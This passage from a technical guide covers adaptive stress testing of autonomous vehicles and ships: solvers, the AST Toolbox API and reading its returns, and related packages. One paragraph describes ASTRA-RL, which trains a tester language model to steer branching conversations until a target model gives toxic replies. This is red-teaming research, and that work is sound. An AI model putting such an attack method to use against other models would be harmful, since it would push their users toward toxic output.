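Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also used the backward algorithm to adapt failures from a simple simulator to a high-fidelity one. A high-fidelity simulator models sensors and vehicle dynamics in detail and runs the complete driving software, so thousands of rollouts take a lot of computing time. The team first used deep RL to find a collision in the simple simulator, then used that collision as the starting failure in the detailed one. The same disturbances may not cause a crash there, but a crash may lie close by, and the random variation in training gives the network a chance to find it.

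Training starts ten steps before the end, and the starting point moves back four steps whenever a batch contains a failure. If a set number of attempts produces no failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five moves in a row without a failure, the solver rejects the collision as a product of the simple simulator's inaccuracy.

Four tests at the crosswalk each simplified the simulator in a different way:

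| What the simple simulator changed | Detailed steps, deep RL alone | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Same, reusing the trained network | Simple steps needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| All values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Tracker switched off | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
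| Basic sensor noise instead of simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The method reduces only the number of detailed steps. With the tracker off, the total number of steps rises from 44,800 to 130,600, so the method saves time only if a simple step takes less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. Industrial simulators can easily meet that condition. In a trial on NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a collision after 4,060 steps in ten hours, or about nine seconds a step. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days. Koren and colleagues did not run deep RL alone on DriveSim, and the system under test was still their simple driving model. The trial therefore shows mainly that the approach works on such a simulator.

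In all four tests, the backward algorithm also found a more likely failure than deep RL found directly. But each result is a single figure, with no range over repeated runs.

Reusing the network from the simple simulator saved the most, but in other trials the reused network found no failure where a fresh one did. The reused network may have already narrowed its Gaussian and been exploring little. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the trained network first and starting from scratch if it fails. They also acknowledge that the search may miss a failure with no counterpart in the simple simulator, because it starts somewhere else.

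### Which solver for which test

Deep RL suits tests with a good distance heuristic and many continuous disturbances, especially when the engineer wants one network to handle a range of starting conditions. Warner and colleagues used another deep RL algorithm, soft actor-critic, on their commercial truck software. They measured a miss by the closest approach during the rollout, which avoids the bias towards stopped cars. After training on one version of the scenario, the network caused a collision in all 100 rollouts with a cut-in distance five metres longer and in all 100 with a distance five metres shorter.

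Tuning is the main risk. In the same study, a learning rate of 0.0003 produced collisions in 96% of 300 training rollouts, while rates of 0.001 and 0.00005 produced them in 3%. An engineer who started with a bad value could easily attribute the low collision rate to a safe truck rather than a badly tuned search.

Tree search is the better choice when the simulator exposes little more than a seed, or when there is no heuristic and the horizon is short. It also suits discrete disturbances. Li, Deng and Sun (2026) used it to choose among fixed combinations of steering and acceleration for one vehicle in simulated Hong Kong traffic, in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*. Of 2,000 searches, 85% caused a collision, and a search produced 428 different collision trajectories on average. Li and colleagues penalised harsh and unrealistic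 driving but did not maximise a probability, so their result shows that tree search can find many collisions in dense traffic, but not that it finds the most likely ones.

Go-Explore is the only one of Koren's solvers that has succeeded on long horizons without a heuristic, and it has done so in only one scenario. The failures it finds tend to be unlikely, so it makes sense to run the backward algorithm afterward. It also makes sense to do this after MCTS when the engineer has enough compute for the extra rollouts.

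## Running a test with the AST Toolbox

The AST Toolbox is a Python package that connects a user's simulator to ready-made solvers for tree search, deep RL and Go-Explore. Koren describes it in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*. In *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, Moss (2021) credits the package to Koren, Xiaobai Ma and Anthony Corso, and says he also contributed to it.

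Kochenderfer's group, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab, opened the code repository in September 2018 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. The first release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, came on 17 May 2020, according to the changelog in the lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2020). A second release that September included fuller documentation and a fix to the backward algorithm.

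The paper describing the Toolbox seems never to have been published. In the formulation paper, Koren and colleagues list it as a submission to a 2019 robotics conference, with Ma as first author. Two years later, Moss cited Koren's 2018 car paper for the Toolbox instead, which would be odd if Ma's paper had been published.

### Wrapping the simulator

The AST Toolbox's central class, ASTEnv, turns the user's simulator into a Gym environment, according to the package's *Usage* page. Gym is a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning in which a program resets the environment, sends it an action, and gets back an observation and a reward. The solvers come from Garage, a library of learning algorithms that succeeded rllab, the library Koren had used for his first car papers. The user writes three classes for ASTEnv to work with.

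ASTSimulator comes first, because it wraps the simulator itself. It needs three functions:

- *simulate* takes a list of disturbances and an initial condition, runs the whole rollout, and returns the step at which a failure occurred, or −1 if there was none.
- *get_reward_info* returns whatever the reward depends on. In the crosswalk example, that means the positions of the car and the pedestrians, and whether the rollout has reached a crash or the horizon.
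- *is_goal* returns true if the current state is in the failure set $E$.

Go-Explore and the backward algorithm also need *clone_state*, which saves the simulator's state as a list of numbers, and *restore_state*, which returns the simulator to a saved state. If the simulator can't jump to a given state, *restore_state* can replay the rollout from the start. The documentation lists both functions as optional for other solvers. But in the AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.envs.ast_env*, ASTEnv calls *clone_state* at every reset and step, whichever solver is running, so writing *clone_state* from the beginning is safer.

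ASTReward has one required function, *give_reward*, which receives the disturbance and the output of *get_reward_info*. In the formulation paper, the simulator outputs how probable each disturbance was. In the toolbox's crosswalk example, the reward class instead calculates this from variances that the user supplies. An engineer who adopts a more realistic pedestrian model therefore has to change the reward as well as the simulator.

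The *action_space* in ASTSpaces sets the smallest and largest value of each component of the disturbance, and the search cannot find a failure that requires values outside these limits. The code printed in the AST Toolbox tutorial lets the four sensor errors range from −3 to 3 for the first pedestrian, but only from 0 to 1 for any further pedestrian. If a user copies the file and adds a second pedestrian, the search can shift that pedestrian's apparent position in only one direction along each axis, and the output would not show this restriction.

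The other function in ASTSpaces, *observation_space*, describes what the solver may receive as input. It also supplies the ranges from which the Toolbox draws initial conditions, if the user wants them to vary.

### Three switches

Three settings tell ASTEnv what kind of simulator it has.

The first, *open_loop*, depends on when the simulator accepts disturbances. Some simulators read a complete scenario file and then run to the end without further input. They need open-loop mode, in which the solver chooses all the disturbances in advance. In closed-loop mode the solver supplies one disturbance at a time, so a rollout can stop as soon as a crash occurs. The AST Toolbox tutorial describes open loop, the default, as far more common.

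The second switch is *blackbox_sim_state*. If the simulator can expose its internal state, turning this switch off lets the solver use that state as input, which can make the search faster. Turning it off requires closed-loop mode, since the solver needs each state before choosing the next disturbance. With the switch on, ASTEnv returns the initial condition as the observation at every step, so the solver has to keep track of the earlier disturbances itself, which a recurrent network can do. An ordinary network would get the same input at all 50 steps and give the same average disturbance each time, so it is a poor choice for a black-box test.

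(The documentation is inconsistent on how these two switches combine. The reference page for ASTEnv rules out closed-loop control of a black box, yet the tutorial's own run uses exactly that combination, and the code allows it.)

The third switch sets whether all rollouts start from one fixed state or each starts from a random one. A fixed start suits an engineer investigating a particular scenario, such as a reported near miss. Random starts suit a survey of a whole class of scenarios, but Koren and Kochenderfer found in 2019 that the network trained on a range of starts failed in some bins where separately trained networks succeeded. Setting this switch explicitly is best because the defaults differ. The wrapper in the AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.simulators* package uses a fixed start by default and calls the option *fixed_initial_state*. ASTEnv uses random starts by default and calls it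 *fixed_init_state*. If a user gives ASTEnv a starting state but forgets the switch, ASTEnv ignores that state and draws random ones.

### The tutorial run

The tutorial tests the crosswalk car from a fixed start. The pedestrian stands four metres from the centre of the car's lane and walks at 1 m/s, while the car is 35 metres away and travelling at 11.17 m/s. The horizon is 50 steps. The solver is PPO with a recurrent network of 64 hidden units, the distance heuristic is on, and training lasts 101 iterations with batches of 5,000 steps.

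That adds up to about 505,000 simulator steps. The tutorial's sample output records a total time of 858 seconds, or about 14 minutes, on the toy simulator. On a simulator as slow as DriveSim, which took Koren's team about nine seconds a step, the same settings would take more than seven weeks. Anyone moving from the tutorial to a detailed simulator has to run far fewer steps or start from failures found in a faster simulator.

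After each iteration, the program prints a table of statistics. The tutorial's sample, from the last iteration, includes these:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of rollouts | 80 |
| Average return | −1,437.22 |
| Best return | −102.079 |
| Worst return | −24,631 |

A *return* is the total reward of one rollout. According to the tutorial, a best return of around −100 in the last several iterations is a sign that everything worked.

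### Reading the returns

The best return is the first result to check, because it can show whether the solver has found a crash. With the reward printed in the tutorial, a run that misses loses at least 100,000 points and a run that crashes usually loses a few hundred at most, so a best return well above −100,000 means that the solver has found a crash. A crash at −100 needed milder disturbances than one at −400. The target of −100 is plausible for this reward, because the generalising network in the efficiency paper, scored in the same way, reached −98.85 at the bin centres.

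The average mostly reflects how many rollouts missed. Suppose 99 rollouts crash with a good score of −150 each, and one ends with the pedestrian five metres from the car, which scores about −150,000. The average is then about −1,650. A poor average late in training is therefore no reason to discard the run, particularly because the solver keeps adding random variation to its disturbances.

The worst return shows how badly the worst rollout missed. Subtracting 100,000 from its absolute value and dividing by 10,000 gives the final distance in metres, though the disturbances along the way can throw this off by a few centimetres.

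That sum fails for the tutorial's own sample, because −24,631 is impossible under the reward printed a few pages earlier. The penalty is too small for a miss and far too large for a crash, since 49 disturbances would have to average a size of about 500. For a pedestrian, that means accelerating at 50 m/s² or more, five times the acceleration of gravity. The figure fits the constants that Koren and colleagues used in 2018, when the penalty for a miss was 10,000 points plus 1,000 per metre. The pedestrian would then have been about 14.5 metres from the car. The number of rollouts also matches the 2018 paper, since 80 rollouts of 50 steps make 4,000 steps, which was the batch size in that paper. The tutorial's settings use 5,000. Most likely somebody updated the code and left the old output in place.

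The old constants also give a rough limit on the number of misses. The 80 returns add up to about −115,000. The worst return was −24,631, and every other miss would have lowered the total by at least 10,000, so at most nine rollouts missed and at least 71 ended in a crash. The current code should give a similar best return but a much worse average and worst return, because the penalty for a miss is now about ten times as large.

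The table shows the best return from the current batch only, so an earlier iteration may have produced a better crash. The tutorial's settings save a snapshot of only the last iteration. To keep earlier crashes, the user has to change that setting or record each rollout with the wrapper's optional *log* function.

### The condition of the code

As of August 2025, when a public index last copied the repository's record, the Toolbox's code had not changed since 8 December 2022 and 22 issues were open. The README in Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2018) still describes the package as under active development. According to the README, users should install it only through Docker, because updates to some underlying packages have caused conflicts. Docker runs a program in an isolated container with the exact versions of everything it needs. The PyPI page lacks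 this warning and still recommends the ordinary installation command, so newcomers who start there may run into these conflicts.

The conflicts are unsurprising. The tutorial's code opens a TensorFlow "session", a feature of the machine-learning library's first version, which Google replaced in 2019. A successor called Gymnasium has replaced Gym. Go-Explore also needs a separate database program, Berkeley DB.

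The Docker version is still worth the trouble for reproducing Koren's crosswalk experiments or learning how AST works. It is hard to recommend for a new project, because the team's safety tests would depend on libraries that few people maintain. The team could reuse the design more easily than the code, since most of what the user writes (the wrapper, the reward and the limits) would carry over to a current library with modest changes.

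### Other packages

Moss wrote POMDPStressTesting.jl in Julia, a language for fast numerical computing, for better performance and access to Julia's existing tools for decision problems. Its interface separates the simulator from the system under test. The simulator has to report how probable each transition was, while the system can remain a black box that returns only whether a failure occurred and how close it came. Besides tree search and deep RL, the package offers the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples disturbances and shifts the sampling towards the best ones. It also includes plain random search as a baseline for checking whether the other methods find likelier failures. Moss and colleagues used the package on a commercial flight management system still in development, so engineers could fix problems before deployment. According to its repository record, SISL's *POMDPStressTesting.jl*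 (2020) was last changed in February 2024, more than a year after the Toolbox was.

NASA's Ames Research Center has its own Julia package, AdaStress, with two interfaces. With a black-box simulator, the solver sets only a random seed, as in Lee's original method. With a "gray-box" simulator, the solver has finer control because it can sample the random variables directly and pass the values back. NASA also lists a feature that the AST Toolbox lacks, a kind of decision tree meant to find patterns across many failures and explain them. This is useful because a successful search can leave an engineer with hundreds of collisions to read through. AdaStress is released under NASA's own open-source agreement, which a company's lawyers may want to review more closely than the MIT licence.

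The Stanford lab's newest package, ASTRA-RL, tests language models. The lab began it in April 2025 and was still changing it that September. It is written in Python, but it can't replace the AST Toolbox for testing a car or a ship, because its disturbances are pieces of text. A "tester" model writes messages to a target model, and a scoring program rates how toxic the exchange becomes. In the default set-up of ASTRA-RL's *Quick Start*, each conversation begins with a harmless passage from Reddit. The tester then writes two messages, the target answers both, and the process repeats from each answer until the conversation is three turns deep. That gives 14 exchanges, and the solver trains the tester to prefer the branches that drew the worse replies.

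### A ship's collision-avoidance system

The 2026 maritime study by Sitorus and colleagues is an example of an AST project built with current tools. The search steered two simulated ships, while a third carried the collision-avoidance system. The simulator was a *co-simulation*, in which separately compiled models of the hull, engine, rudder and autopilot run side by side and exchange only their inputs and outputs, so several companies can contribute models without revealing how those models work. The team wrote their own wrapper around the simulator with Gymnasium and used solvers from stable-baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

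They also changed how often the solver acts, because a solver that adjusts a ship's course at every step tends to produce jerky pursuits that no real captain would attempt. Instead, the solver chose a new waypoint only when a ship reached its last one, with at most five waypoints per ship and turns of no more than 30 degrees. The reward favoured smooth courses but also favoured steering towards an interception, so the solver was not strictly looking for the most likely collision.

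The system under test had a known weakness. It could respond to only one ship at a time, always by halving the throttle and turning to starboard. Three solvers each trained five times on 100 traffic situations:

| Solver | Average share of situations with a collision | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| Ordinary PPO | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% |

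Sitorus and colleagues chose the recurrent network because a co-simulation hides part of its state, and they credit its memory for the higher average, but the evidence for that is thin. Ordinary PPO did better in three of the five runs, and the gap between the averages is smaller than the spread of either solver. Both solvers also received the positions and speeds of all three ships, so memory may have added little. The recurrent network was more consistent, which is useful when a single training run takes about five days on 64 processor cores. The percentages describe the situations used in training, so they don't show how well any of the solvers would do in new traffic.

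The most useful result for anyone planning repeated tests came when Sitorus and colleagues made the ship turn to port instead of starboard. They ran the trained recurrent solver again without retraining it, and collisions fell from 68% to 19%. A team that had just updated its software could easily mistake such a drop for a great improvement in safety. But after further training on both versions, the solver caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. Most of the drop had occurred because the solver had learned to exploit a turn the ship no longer made.
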